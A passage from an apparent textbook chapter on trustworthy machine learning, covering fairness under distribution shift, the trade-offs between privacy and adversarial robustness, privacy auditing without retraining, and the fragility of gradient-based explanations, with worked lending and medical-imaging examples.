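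On the Adult census data, near-perfect parity reduced accuracy more when the groups' new base rates were further apart. The loss was half a point with rates of 20 and 25 percent, and 2.5 points with rates of 15 and 40 percent. In both experiments, the researchers built the new population so that the inputs typical of each outcome stayed the same. The results therefore confirm the algebra, but are not evidence that real changes follow the same pattern.

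The guarantee for equalized odds also holds only while the model and its cutoffs stay the same. Suppose the hospital flags everyone with an estimated risk above 20 percent. Once the disease has spread to half of a group, a member with an old estimate of 20 percent has a true risk of about 37 percent. If the hospital corrected its estimates and kept the cutoff at 20 percent, it would flag more people in that group, both ill and healthy, and the correction would break equalized odds.

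### Changes that reverse the result

Other kinds of change can preserve demographic parity and break equalized odds. For example, a lender might approve every salaried applicant and refuse every self-employed one. Two groups of applicants start with the figures from the earlier lending example. In each group, 80 percent are salaried, with a default rate of 5 percent, and 20 percent are self-employed, with a default rate of 20 percent. One group then goes through one of the three shifts in that example, and the other stays the same.

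| Change in one group | Approved | Approved among those who would repay | Approved among those who would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 82.6% | 50% |
| Label shift: defaults rise to 12.5% | 78.5% | 82.6% | 50% |
| Covariate shift: half are now self-employed | 50% | 54.3% | 20% |
| Concept drift: self-employed defaults double | 80% | 86.4% | 33.3% |

Asiaee and Aryan prove that under label shift, equalized odds still holds but demographic parity fails slightly. Under covariate shift, both criteria fail by a wide margin. Under concept drift, demographic parity still holds exactly because the applications don't change, but equalized odds fails.

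Equalized odds is therefore the more durable criterion only when base rates change and nothing else does. As with label shift in general, such a change is most plausible when the outcome causes the inputs, so medical images should be a favorable case for the theorem.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether models that are fair at one hospital stay fair at others. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. The models covered four diagnostic labels and four ways of grouping patients (by age, sex, race, and sex and race together), with six training methods and various settings. They then tested the models on five other collections of X-rays, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

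They compared groups on the kind of error most likely to delay treatment, either missing a disease or declaring an ill patient healthy. With ordinary training, the gaps between young and old patients reached 30 percentage points. Several methods designed to reduce such gaps closed them on the Boston images with little loss of overall performance. But for the label that means "nothing wrong", models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps between groups in how well their estimated probabilities matched the true frequencies.

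Models that performed well overall in Boston also tended to perform well elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For each of the 16 combinations of label and patient grouping, Yang and colleagues compared the models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps on images from elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs when patients were grouped by age. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in 3 more.

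A model can also lose its fairness while getting worse for everyone. One model, trained on images from Stanford, wrongly classified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate on Stanford images. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

### Which assumption failed

Disease rates differed widely between the collections. An enlarged heart appeared in 2.5 percent of the images from one American collection and 22.6 percent of those from Vietnam. Under Asiaee and Aryan's assumptions, each model would have had the same gap in error rates in every collection despite these differences, apart from sampling error, and all 16 correlations would have been close to 1.

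Either the images typical of a given diagnosis within a group or the rule that turned the model's scores into decisions must therefore have changed. The images very probably did. About 22 percent of patients in the Vietnamese collection were under 18, while the Boston data had no patients that young, so a typical X-ray of a male patient with an enlarged heart would differ between the two even if the scanners were identical. Differences in labeling can also change which images a diagnosis covers, as when one hospital records only severe cases and another records mild ones as well.

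The decision rule also changed. Yang and colleagues chose a new cutoff for each dataset to maximize a score that combines the share of ill patients found with the share of flagged patients who are ill. The best cutoff depends on how common the disease is, so base rates could affect the error rates. The study does not show how much of the change in fairness came from the cutoffs and how much from the images.

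Separate evidence suggests that new cutoffs are not the whole explanation. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models tested on outside X-ray collections typically still caught most cases of disease but raised many more false alarms, sometimes flagging nearly everyone. A change in disease rates alone would not have this effect on a fixed model.

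### Which models stayed fairest

A hospital that buys a model usually has to choose it before seeing how it performs on its own patients. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing a model using only the original data, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and patient grouping. On average, choosing the model whose internal representations contained the least information about a patient's group led to smaller fairness gaps on the outside data than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. To measure this information, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict age, sex or race from the numbers that a model computes just before its diagnosis.

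DANN performed best on average among the training methods. It trains a second network to identify the patient's group from the main network's internal representation, while the main network learns to prevent this. The reported p-values for these comparisons, as low as $10^{-117}$, are too small to come from 42 settings. They seem to come from treating 1,000 resamplings of the same results as separate observations, so they greatly overstate the certainty.

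Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, challenge the advice to remove demographic information. If a model's internal representation has the same distribution in every group, the model must make positive decisions at the same rate in every group, which is demographic parity. When two groups have different base rates, their error rates must then add up to at least the difference between those base rates. For the hospital with base rates of 30 and 50 percent, the error rates would add up to at least 20 percent.

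The alternative is to make the representation the same only among people with the same outcome, which leads to equalized odds. Parikh and colleagues compared both versions to ordinary training on several datasets. The table shows how well the models ranked people (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) and the gap in error rates between groups.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Same for all members of each group | Same among people with the same outcome |
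|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ranking | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Adult | Gap in error rates | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch | Ranking | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Dutch | Gap in error rates | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities & Crime | Ranking | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Communities & Crime | Gap in error rates | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Removing all group information widened the gap in error rates in all three datasets and made the models much worse at ranking. The version that takes outcomes into account did better on Adult and Dutch but not on Communities & Crime. Building on work by Asiaee and Aryan, Parikh and colleagues also prove that this version survives a change in base rates, while the other does not.

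On that reasoning, the version that takes outcomes into account should also do best in a new hospital. But Yang and colleagues tested such a variant of DANN, and plain DANN still had the smallest average gap. Work by Parikh and colleagues may explain this. They found that most well-known methods do not fully remove the information they target, and they suspect that the benefits in earlier studies came from this incomplete removal. Reducing a model's reliance on group membership might therefore help even when eliminating it would do harm.

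Their experiments don't settle the disagreement. For chest X-rays, they changed the disease rate among women within a single collection but did not test the models on images from another hospital. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* reports that researchers have shown that models encode demographic information, but have seldom tested directly whether the models use it to predict disease.

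Fairness and performance can also improve together at a new hospital. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on about 200,000 X-rays from Stanford and used its output as extra training data for a diagnostic model. On X-rays from another institution, the model's average ranking score rose by 5.2 percent, and the difference in that score between men and women shrank by 44.6 percent. A smaller difference in ranking score does not guarantee equal error rates at any given cutoff, so this result is not directly comparable with the gaps Yang and colleagues measured.

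### Fairness advice on slightly different data

Standard advice on how to make a model fair may fail on data only slightly different from the data it was based on. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this with causal graphs in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*. For the Adult data, a standard algorithm did not determine the direction of some arrows in the graph, so gender might influence occupation or the reverse. They generated a new dataset from each version of the graph and trained models with some of the inputs left out.

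With one version, leaving out working hours and marital status widened the gap in true positive rates between men and women by 15 points. With the other, leaving out inputs narrowed the gap in every case Monjezi and colleagues tried, by up to 13 points. A developer with only the original data could not have known which result to expect. They also tested two popular methods that adjust a finished model's decisions to make them fairer, and found that in most cases neither was reliable across similar datasets.

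### Guarantees over a range of shifts

An auditor can calculate the worst fairness gap that any change in the data within a set limit could produce, instead of measuring fairness on one dataset. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, do this for all distributions within a chosen distance of the observed data. They keep the frequency of each group and outcome fixed and let the inputs within each group and outcome vary, which is the opposite of the change that Asiaee and Aryan study.

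The calculation is easiest to follow when each person's inputs can move by at most a distance $\delta$. Suppose 3 percent of the ill patients in one group are within $\delta$ of being flagged, and 4 percent of the ill patients in the other are within $\delta$ of no longer being flagged. The worst shift moves the first set over the cutoff and the second set back under it, which changes the difference in true positive rates by 7 percentage points. For equalized odds, this bound would still hold if base rates also changed, because the calculation doesn't use them.

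Ehyaei and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition for keeping the gap below a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$|F|+\frac{P(\text{within }\delta\text{ of the cutoff})}{\min(p_0,p_1)}\le\varepsilon$$

Here $F$ is the gap in the observed data, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the population shares of the two sets of people being compared. Suppose a lender has a gap of 2 points, and 1 percent of all applicants are within $\delta$ of the cutoff. If the smaller set makes up 10 percent of applicants, the lender can guarantee only that the gap will be at most 12 points. To check equalized odds, the lender has to compare defaulters in one group with defaulters in the other. If a minority makes up 20 percent of applicants and a tenth of its members would default, the smaller set is the minority's defaulters, who are only 2 percent of applicants, and the guarantee weakens to 52 points. The formula allows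 for the possibility that everyone near the cutoff belongs to the smaller set, so fairness towards small minorities is the hardest to certify.

Small samples make the gap between groups uncertain even before the data changes. With 100 ill patients in each group and a true positive rate of 80 percent in both, the measured gap has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. When Ehyaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 records from standard datasets, the measured fairness of the same model varied widely, notably on home equity credit data. Their guarantee allows for sampling error. An audit of this kind doesn't reduce accuracy because it doesn't change the model, but changing a model to pass the audit might reduce it.

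### The cost in accuracy

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, train models to stay fair as the proportions of groups in the population change. When only these proportions change, the gap between groups in a fixed model's rate of positive decisions stays the same, but the overall rate changes. If a model gives positive decisions to 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, its overall rate falls from 80 to 40 percent as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. Keeping the overall rate near a target for every mix therefore requires the two groups' rates to be close. The paper's method combines many simple models, most of them trained on data reweighted to represent different mixes.

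They trained models on California census data to predict income and tested them in 11 other states, where 68 to 95 percent of residents were White. They compared their method with ordinary training, a standard parity constraint and Shifty, a 2022 method that returns a model only if it can guarantee fairness with high confidence.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in positive decisions | Largest distance from the target rate in any state |
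|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Standard parity constraint | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Taturyan and colleagues | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points |

The new method was slightly more accurate than ordinary training in the other states, but its average gap was 5.2 points, above the researchers' limit of 1 point. The guarantee covers changes in the proportions of groups, and the states also differ from California in other ways. Shifty kept the average gap below 1 point but lost ten points of accuracy, and its rate of positive decisions was so far from the target that few users could have accepted it.

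On the Adult dataset, Shifty's accuracy was up to 30 points below that of ordinary training, and in some settings it returned no model in up to half of the runs. The method from Taturyan and colleagues also lost more accuracy on Adult than the standard constraint did when the limit on the parity gap was tight.

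## Privacy and robustness

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool, but can also make it easier to find out whose records were in its training data. Differential privacy protects those records, and its effect on robustness depends on the kind of attack.

### Neighborhoods around training records

Adversarial training alters Ben's loan application, within a set limit, in the way that most misleads the model, and trains the model on the altered version so that the decision stays correct under any small change to his record. This can be done only for borrowers who, like Ben, are in the training data. For a new applicant, a small change in the figures may still flip the decision, and this difference gives an attacker a clue about who was in the data.

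Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defenses and found that all six made membership inference easier. Three of them train the model on altered inputs. The other three calculate an upper limit on the loss that any permitted alteration could cause, and train the model to reduce that limit. The table shows results for the first three on CIFAR-10 photographs. Half the photographs in the membership inference test came from the training data, so blind guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

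| Training method | Robust accuracy, training photographs | Robust accuracy, new photographs | Correct guesses about membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |
| Variant that penalizes large alterations instead of forbidding them | 40.6% | 25.9% | 67.2% |
| Variant that penalizes changes in the network's output | 76.1% | 46.5% | 67.1% |

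The gap between the two robust accuracies accounts for most of the leak in the second row. An attacker who alters each photograph, then guesses "member" if the network still classifies it correctly and "non-member" otherwise, would be right for 96.1 percent of the training photographs and 53.4 percent of the new ones, or 74.7 percent overall. Song and colleagues did only slightly better by using the network's confidence. Without adversarial training, the network correctly classified every unaltered training photograph and 95 percent of new ones, so guessing from whether it classified them correctly would be right only 52.5 percent of the time.

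The last row suggests that part of this leak is avoidable. That network was as robust on new photographs as the one in the second row, but it fitted the altered training photographs less closely and leaked less about them. The gap does not fully explain the leak, though, because it is only about 15 points in the third row, yet the attacker did as well there as in the last row.

Song and colleagues also report the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which the attacker's accuracy exceeds 50 percent. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 14.9 to 51.3 percent. The largest increase, by a factor of 4.5, was on a face dataset with only 1,900 training images.

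These figures are for an attacker in a favorable position. The researchers used the cutoff that gave the most correct guesses, which a real attacker would have to estimate. Also, usually few of the people an attacker might ask about are in the training data. If one in a hundred were, the simple rule above would flag 96 percent of the members and 47 percent of everyone else, so only about 2 percent of the people flagged would be members.

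### Reconstructing faces

Model inversion attacks test for a different kind of leak. In the usual test, the attacker has full access to a face recognition network and uses it to reconstruct pictures of people's faces. A separate face classifier then tries to identify the person in each picture, and leakage is the share of pictures for which its first guess is correct.

*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) studied three defenses meant to limit how much a network retains about its training images. All three reduced leakage but also made the networks easier to fool. Leakage was almost a linear function of robust accuracy, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit). Each percentage point less leakage went with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on how large an alteration the robustness test allowed.

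Their explanation is that a robust network relies on features people can see, such as the shape of a face, and an attacker can turn those back into a portrait. A network that relies on non-robust features, the patterns a tiny change can reverse, may recognize people just as well while containing little that looks like them. To test this, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training so that it rewarded non-robust features, and the share of recognizable reconstructions fell from 84 to 6.5 percent. This is stronger evidence than the straight line because they changed the features on purpose.

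Two further experiments distinguish inversion from memorization. In one, the team shuffled the names on the training photographs. The network memorized 99.6 percent of the false names, yet inversion failed because no visible feature went with any name. In the other, they deleted more than 97 percent of the pixels in each training photograph, and an attacker could still reconstruct the faces. Inversion recovers what a person generally looks like, which a network can learn without storing any single picture.

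A network can therefore resist inversion and still reveal which photographs it was trained on. Inversion revealed nothing from the network trained with shuffled names, but that network gave the assigned name for 99.6 percent of its training photographs and about 0.1 percent of new ones. Anyone who knew the assigned names could identify its training photographs almost perfectly.

The same three researchers then tested whether the straight line held for a wider set of models, including newer defenses and networks with adversarial training. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) applies the published formula to these models.

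| Models and measurement | Pseudo-$R^2$ | Typical error in predicted leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Three original defenses | 0.952 | 5.0 points |
| Wider set, standard testing | 0.317 | 34.3 points |
| Wider set, stronger testing | 0.740 | 15.6 points |

Under standard testing, adversarially trained networks leaked far less than the formula predicted, and some newer defenses seemed to provide privacy without reducing robustness. But measured leakage can also be low because the attack was ineffective. When Smith and colleagues adapted the attack to the models, measured leakage on one face dataset rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. For one of the newer defenses, it rose from 10.5 to 69.2 percent.

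The results also depended on which classifier was used to evaluate the reconstructed pictures. For one adversarially trained network, a standard classifier recognized 43.0 percent of them, while an adversarially trained classifier recognized 90.1 percent. The last row of the table uses both the adapted attacks and the adversarially trained classifier.

The improved fit supports a link between robustness and inversion, but part of the improvement may come from the choice of classifier used to judge the pictures. A robust classifier relies on visible features, which are also the features that robust networks should reveal according to the theory. Smith and colleagues treat neither classifier as the truth, and having people judge the same pictures would be a useful check. An error of almost 16 points is too large for robust accuracy to replace a privacy test. Both papers study only face recognition,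 where each label is one person.

### What clipping does to small groups

Suppose DP-SGD clips gradients to a maximum length of 1. An ordinary borrower's gradient has length 1, and a farmer's has length 10 because the model predicts farmers badly. Clipping shortens the farmer's gradient to 1 and leaves the ordinary borrower's unchanged. If a batch contains ten ordinary borrowers and one farmer whose gradient points the opposite way, the gradients cancel without clipping. With clipping, the ordinary borrowers outweigh the farmer by 10 to 1.

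Better optimization can't remove this conflict entirely, because a model can predict some rare cases only if it trained on them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), describes a standard measure of memorization: the probability that a model gets a training case right, minus the probability that it would have done so without training on that case. Differential privacy limits this difference. If the model would get an unusual farmer's loan right 20 percent of the time without the record, including the record can raise this to at most 22 percent at $\epsilon=0.1$ and 54 percent at $\epsilon=1$, plus $\delta$. The same limit applies to a mislabeled record, which the model ought to ignore, because the definition of differential privacy doesn't distinguish rare records from wrong ones.

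Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, work out what DP-SGD does to small groups in a simplified image classifier. Each image has two patches. One contains a feature that identifies the class, in either a common or a rare form, and the other contains only random noise. In their upper bound on the test loss for each group, the part due to privacy is proportional to

$$\frac{m}{\Lambda\,\gamma\,\mathcal F},\qquad \mathcal F=\frac{\|u\|}{\sigma_n},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{C}{\|u\|+\sigma_p\sqrt d}$$

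Here $m$ is the number of neurons per class, $\gamma$ is the group's share of the training data, and $\mathcal F$ measures the strength of the group's feature, $\|u\|$, relative to the privacy noise $\sigma_n$. The clipping factor $\Lambda$ depends on the limit $C$, the background noise $\sigma_p$ and the number of values in a patch, $d$. A group does worse if it is small or its feature is weak.

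In Xu and Chen's simulation, the best-served group had a feature strength of 4 and made up 44 percent of the data, while the worst-served had a strength of 0.5 and made up 11 percent. With $\sigma_p=0.2$ and $d=100$, the privacy term in the upper bound is about 13 times as large for the worst-served group. Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the expected loss that gets worse in the same two ways, which matters because a larger upper bound alone does not prove a larger loss.

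Tests on real records show a similar pattern. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy and membership inference separately for each group, using ten variants of six datasets. Differential privacy reliably made membership harder to infer, but its effect on accuracy was uneven. Some groups kept acceptable accuracy, while others, often the underrepresented ones, fell to nearly random accuracy. The paper also cites earlier findings that underrepresented groups are often the easiest targets for membership inference, so the groups that most need the protection may lose the most accuracy from it. Methods for making models fairer did not always increase the privacy risk, and their effect varied with the type of model, the size of the group and the method.

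A common way to reduce the accuracy lost to privacy is to train first on public data without noise, then use DP-SGD only for a shorter round on the private records. This works less well if the private data have shifted from the public data. Xu and Chen simulated such a shift by rotating images between the two rounds. A larger network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91 percent with no rotation to 37 percent with a rotation of 67.5 degrees. They did not report how much accuracy non-private training would have lost, so the fall can't be attributed to privacy alone. Still, a lender that trains first on an old public dataset can't assume that the benefit will last.

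### Does private training make models easier to fool?

Altering an image changes each neuron's input by the product of the neuron's weights and the alteration, so larger weights make the same alteration more damaging. The noise in DP-SGD pushes the weights in random directions. Over $T$ steps in $d$ directions, these pushes typically move the weights a distance proportional to $\sigma_n\sqrt{Td}$, and Xu and Chen's bound on the loss under attack contains a term of that form. The network also learns some of the noise as if it were a pattern, and an attacker can exploit this irrelevant pattern.

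This part of the theory is weaker than the part about small groups, because it includes only an upper bound. The experiments on real images don't make up for this, because they include no non-private network for comparison. At $\epsilon=3$, a privately trained network classified 58 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but only 3 percent under an attack limited to 4 steps on the 255-step color scale. Tsipras and colleagues' non-private network classified only 1 percent correctly under an attack half that size, so the 3 percent is not evidence that private training reduced robustness.

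Other researchers disagree about whether private training makes models less robust. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, warn that gradient masking may hide some of the harm. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients no longer lead an attack towards misleading inputs, although such inputs still exist. The attack fails and the model appears robust, much as some face recognition networks appeared private until Smith and colleagues adapted their attacks. By contrast, *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) argues that private training and robustness are compatible. A developer who uses DP-SGD should therefore measure robust accuracy again, with more than one kind of attack.

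### How privacy limits poisoned records

Differential privacy is more clearly useful against an attacker who tampers with the training data. If one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$, then $k$ records can change it by a factor of at most $e^{k\epsilon}$, ignoring $\delta$. Suppose the lender trains with $\epsilon=0.1$, and 5 percent of training runs on clean data would produce a model that approves a certain fraudster. The fraudster could raise this to at most 13.6 percent by adding ten fake loans to the data, whatever those loans contained.

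The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of fakes grows. For the 100 fake loans in the earlier poisoning example, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee rules out nothing. To keep 100 fakes from more than doubling any probability, the lender would need an $\epsilon$ of about 0.007. At that level, its 50 genuine farmers could not have much influence either.

### From privacy to certified robustness

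The same mathematics can protect a trained model's decisions against changes to its inputs. The lender adds random noise to an application's figures, rather than during training, then runs the model on many noisy copies and takes the majority decision. It chooses enough noise that any permitted change to the application can alter the probability of each decision by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$. This is the definition of differential privacy, with two versions of one application in place of two datasets.

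Suppose the model refuses a bad applicant in 90 percent of the noisy runs and approves in 10 percent. At $\epsilon=1$, no lie within the permitted limit can raise the share of approvals above 27.2 percent, so the majority decision remains a refusal. The guarantee holds up to an $\epsilon$ of about 1.6, where approvals could reach 50 percent. Unlike a robust accuracy figure, this certificate covers every attack within the limit, known or unknown.

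*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends the argument to attackers who tamper with both the training data and the input, as when poisoned images teach a model to respond to a trigger pattern. Let $\delta(\epsilon)$ be the smallest $\delta$ that makes the guarantee true at each $\epsilon$, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of votes for the leading answer and the runner-up. For one kind of tampering, the answer cannot change if

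$$\max_\epsilon e^{-\epsilon}\bigl(p_1-\delta(\epsilon)\bigr)+\max_\epsilon e^{-\epsilon}\bigl(1-p_2-\delta(\epsilon)\bigr)>1$$

The first term is the lowest share of votes the leading answer could receive. The second is the lowest share that answers other than the runner-up could receive. If the two add up to more than 1, the leading answer stays ahead. The method calculates $\delta(\epsilon)$ separately for training and for prediction and combines the two numerically, so a developer can pair DP-SGD with noise on the inputs. The researchers obtained such certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

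To certify a decision, the lender must run the model many times on each application with added noise. Noise large enough to hide a lie also blurs true differences between applicants. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote over the noisy runs, not to the original model on its own, and a close vote gets no certificate.

Certified robustness is compatible with the finding that DP-SGD may make models easier to fool, because the noise enters at different points. DP-SGD adds noise during training to hide the effect of single training records, and its guarantee does not cover changes to a later input. Adding noise to the inputs protects against those changes, but it does not protect the privacy of people whose records are in the training data.

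### When an audit mistakes age for leakage

A privacy audit uses an attack to find a lower bound on $\epsilon$. If the attack succeeds more often than some value of $\epsilon$ allows, the true $\epsilon$ must be larger. For the network with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the simple rule classifies 53.4 percent of new photographs as outside the training set, but only 3.9 percent of training photographs, a ratio of almost 14. Ignoring $\delta$ and sampling error, $\epsilon$ must therefore be at least 2.6.

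This reasoning assumes that the two sets of photographs are alike except that one was in the training data. That is a fair assumption with CIFAR-10, since both sets come from the same collection. But an outside auditor of a finished model often has to use records from after its training. Suppose 80 percent of the borrowers in the lender's training data are salaried and the rest are self-employed, and the auditor compares them with recent applicants who are half salaried and half self-employed. Guessing "not a member" for everyone self-employed would be right for 50 percent of the recent applicants and wrong for 20 percent of the old borrowers. The auditor would report an $\epsilon$ of at least 0.92, although the guesses never used the model.

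Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, propose two corrections. Both begin by estimating the probability $\pi(x)$ that a record is a member, judging only by its contents. The apparent evidence of membership then splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{member}\mid x,\theta)}{P(\text{non-member}\mid x,\theta)}=\log\frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}+\text{evidence from the model }\theta$$

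The first correction subtracts the largest value of the shift term for any record from the whole result. For the lender this value is 0.92, so an audit that reported 1.5 would be left with 0.58. The second correction treats each record separately and randomly discards guesses that the shift makes easy. In one version, it keeps a guess about a salaried person with probability 62.5 percent and one about a self-employed person with probability 40 percent. Out of 2,000 records, half of them members, about 1,090 would count. The auditor loses some precision but avoids applying the worst case to every record.

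Cebere and colleagues tested the second correction on GPT-2, a small language model, as it trained repeatedly on Wikipedia text. The non-members were passages generated by another model. They measured leakage with $\mu$, where 0 means no leakage. If half the records were members, the best possible attacker would guess right 69 percent of the time at $\mu=1$ and 84 percent of the time at $\mu=2$. The corrected bounds are ranges because the team estimated $\pi(x)$ in six ways.

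| Passes through the training text | Uncorrected lower bound on $\mu$ | Corrected lower bound on $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.725 | 0.172–0.211 |
| 75 | 1.399 | 0.498–0.577 |
| 150 | 1.856 | 0.670–0.758 |

The uncorrected bounds were roughly two and a half to four times as large. The corrected bounds still rose with every row, as expected if the model was memorizing more of its text. The true $\mu$ was unknown here, but the team also simulated a case where it was two-thirds. As the shift grew, the uncorrected audit eventually overstated the leakage, while the corrected audits did not.

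Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, using data separated by a real gap in time, in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing without Retraining*. They trained GPT-2 further on scientific papers from February 2023 and used papers from February 2026 as non-members. Their method learns from the newer papers how an attack's score depends on a paper's content, and uses this to predict what non-members from 2023 would have scored. It then subtracts a safety margin, estimated by making similar predictions among the newer papers, where the true scores are known. An audit with real non-members from 2023 gave a lower bound on $\mu$ of 1.49. Two versions of the new method gave slightly lower bounds, 1.37 and 1.39, and so did not overstate the leak.

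The correction lowered the bound more in other tests. When Yang and colleagues strongly changed the brightness of the comparison photographs for an image classifier, the uncorrected bound rose from 0.76 to 1.51, and one version of their method brought it down to 0.42. The guarantee also depends on assumptions that an auditor can't fully check, including that the predictions from new papers to old ones are no less reliable than the practice predictions. Yang and colleagues advise reporting the larger of the two versions' bounds, which makes overstatement more likely than using either version chosen in advance.

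### When no correction can work

If the old and new records do not overlap at all, an auditor can't tell whether a model distinguishes them by age or by leaking its training data. Cebere and colleagues prove this by comparing two procedures. The first ignores the training data and produces a model that outputs "yes" for every old record and "no" for every new one, so it is perfectly private. The second does the same, except that its model also outputs "yes" for any new record in the training data, so it is not private. When all the training records are old, the two procedures produce identical models. A valid audit may flag the private procedure only rarely, say 5 percent of the time, so it can flag the leaky one no more often.

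In this construction, the leaky procedure would expose only new records, none of which were in the training data. But an auditor who can query the model only about known members and newer non-members faces a similar problem with old records, because a model that identifies exactly the borrowers it was trained on gives this auditor the same outputs as one that outputs "yes" for every application from before 2024.

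Earlier researchers had compared emails from the company Enron, which were in one model's training data, with a collection of spam. Cebere and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly without using the model. After they corrected for this difference, the lower bound on leakage was zero. The comparison therefore could not show that the model leaked training data, though the model may still have leaked some.

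Even an official test set may be a poor comparison. In a collection of wildlife photographs, Cebere and colleagues could often distinguish the training images from test images that were supposed to come from the same distribution. Such differences can make an audit overstate leakage, but near-duplicates can make it understate leakage. Automatic cameras take several nearly identical pictures of the same animal. If some are in the training data and others serve as non-members, the model responds to them similarly, so an audit may show little leakage even when the model has memorized a great deal.

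The lender can avoid most of these problems by setting aside a random sample of each year's loans before training, but it must keep those records for as long as it wants to audit the model. An outside auditor cannot create such a sample after the model has been trained.

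## Explanations and robustness

When a lender refuses Ana a loan, it can tell her which inputs raised her estimated risk or what she would have to change to be approved. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, stable if it barely changes between similar cases, and valid over time if it still holds after the lender updates the model.

An explanation can have one of these properties without the others. If a lender told every refused applicant "your debts are too high", its explanations would be perfectly stable, but they would be false for people it refused because of missed payments. The advice to Ana to lower her debt ratio to 0.30 is faithful to the current model but may be useless next year.

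### The same decision for different reasons

Many attribution methods for neural networks use the gradient of the model's score with respect to its inputs, which measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in each input. For a photograph, this gives a saliency map that highlights the most influential pixels.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if an imperceptible change to the input can alter it substantially without changing the predicted label. If $I(x)$ is the attribution for input $x$ and $D$ measures how much two attributions differ, the attacker solves

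$$\max_{\delta}\ D\bigl(I(x),I(x+\delta)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\ \text{ and an unchanged label}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the most that any one input may change.

Suppose, for example, that a lender's network computes two quantities, $5\times\text{debt ratio}$ and $2.4-0.1\times\text{years in job}$. It uses the larger one as the risk score, and the lender refuses anyone above 1.5. An applicant with four years in the job and a debt ratio of 0.41 scores 2.05, and the gradient attributes the score entirely to the debt ratio. At a debt ratio of 0.39, the first quantity falls to 1.95, so the score is 2.00 and the gradient attributes it entirely to years in the job, even though the lender still refuses the applicant.

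Both attributions are faithful, because the model responds to different inputs on either side of the switch. Ghorbani and colleagues explain that the decision boundaries of deep networks consist of many nearly flat pieces, and that explanations are especially fragile where the pieces meet. In a smooth model, a small change $\delta$ alters the score by roughly $g\cdot\delta$ and the gradient by roughly $H\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The attacker looks for a change that alters the score little and the gradient a lot, and a photograph with 150,000 color values has many directions to try.

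Ghorbani and colleagues tested attacks on three attribution methods, using 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. The attacks could greatly change the saliency maps these methods produced without changing the network's label. One attack lowered the importance scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the center of the highlighted area, and a third concentrated the highlighting in a region of the attacker's choice. Explanations that name the most influential training examples were similarly vulnerable.

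*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) describes two almost identical photographs that a network identified as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 73.08 and 73.07 percent, but whose saliency maps looked very different. Searching for such pairs took too much computation to repeat on more than a few photographs, so the example does not show how common they are.

Robust accuracy can't reveal this problem because it measures only whether the label is correct. A model could correctly identify a tumor and still mislead a doctor who used the highlighted area to decide where to take a biopsy.

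### A model that hides its reasons

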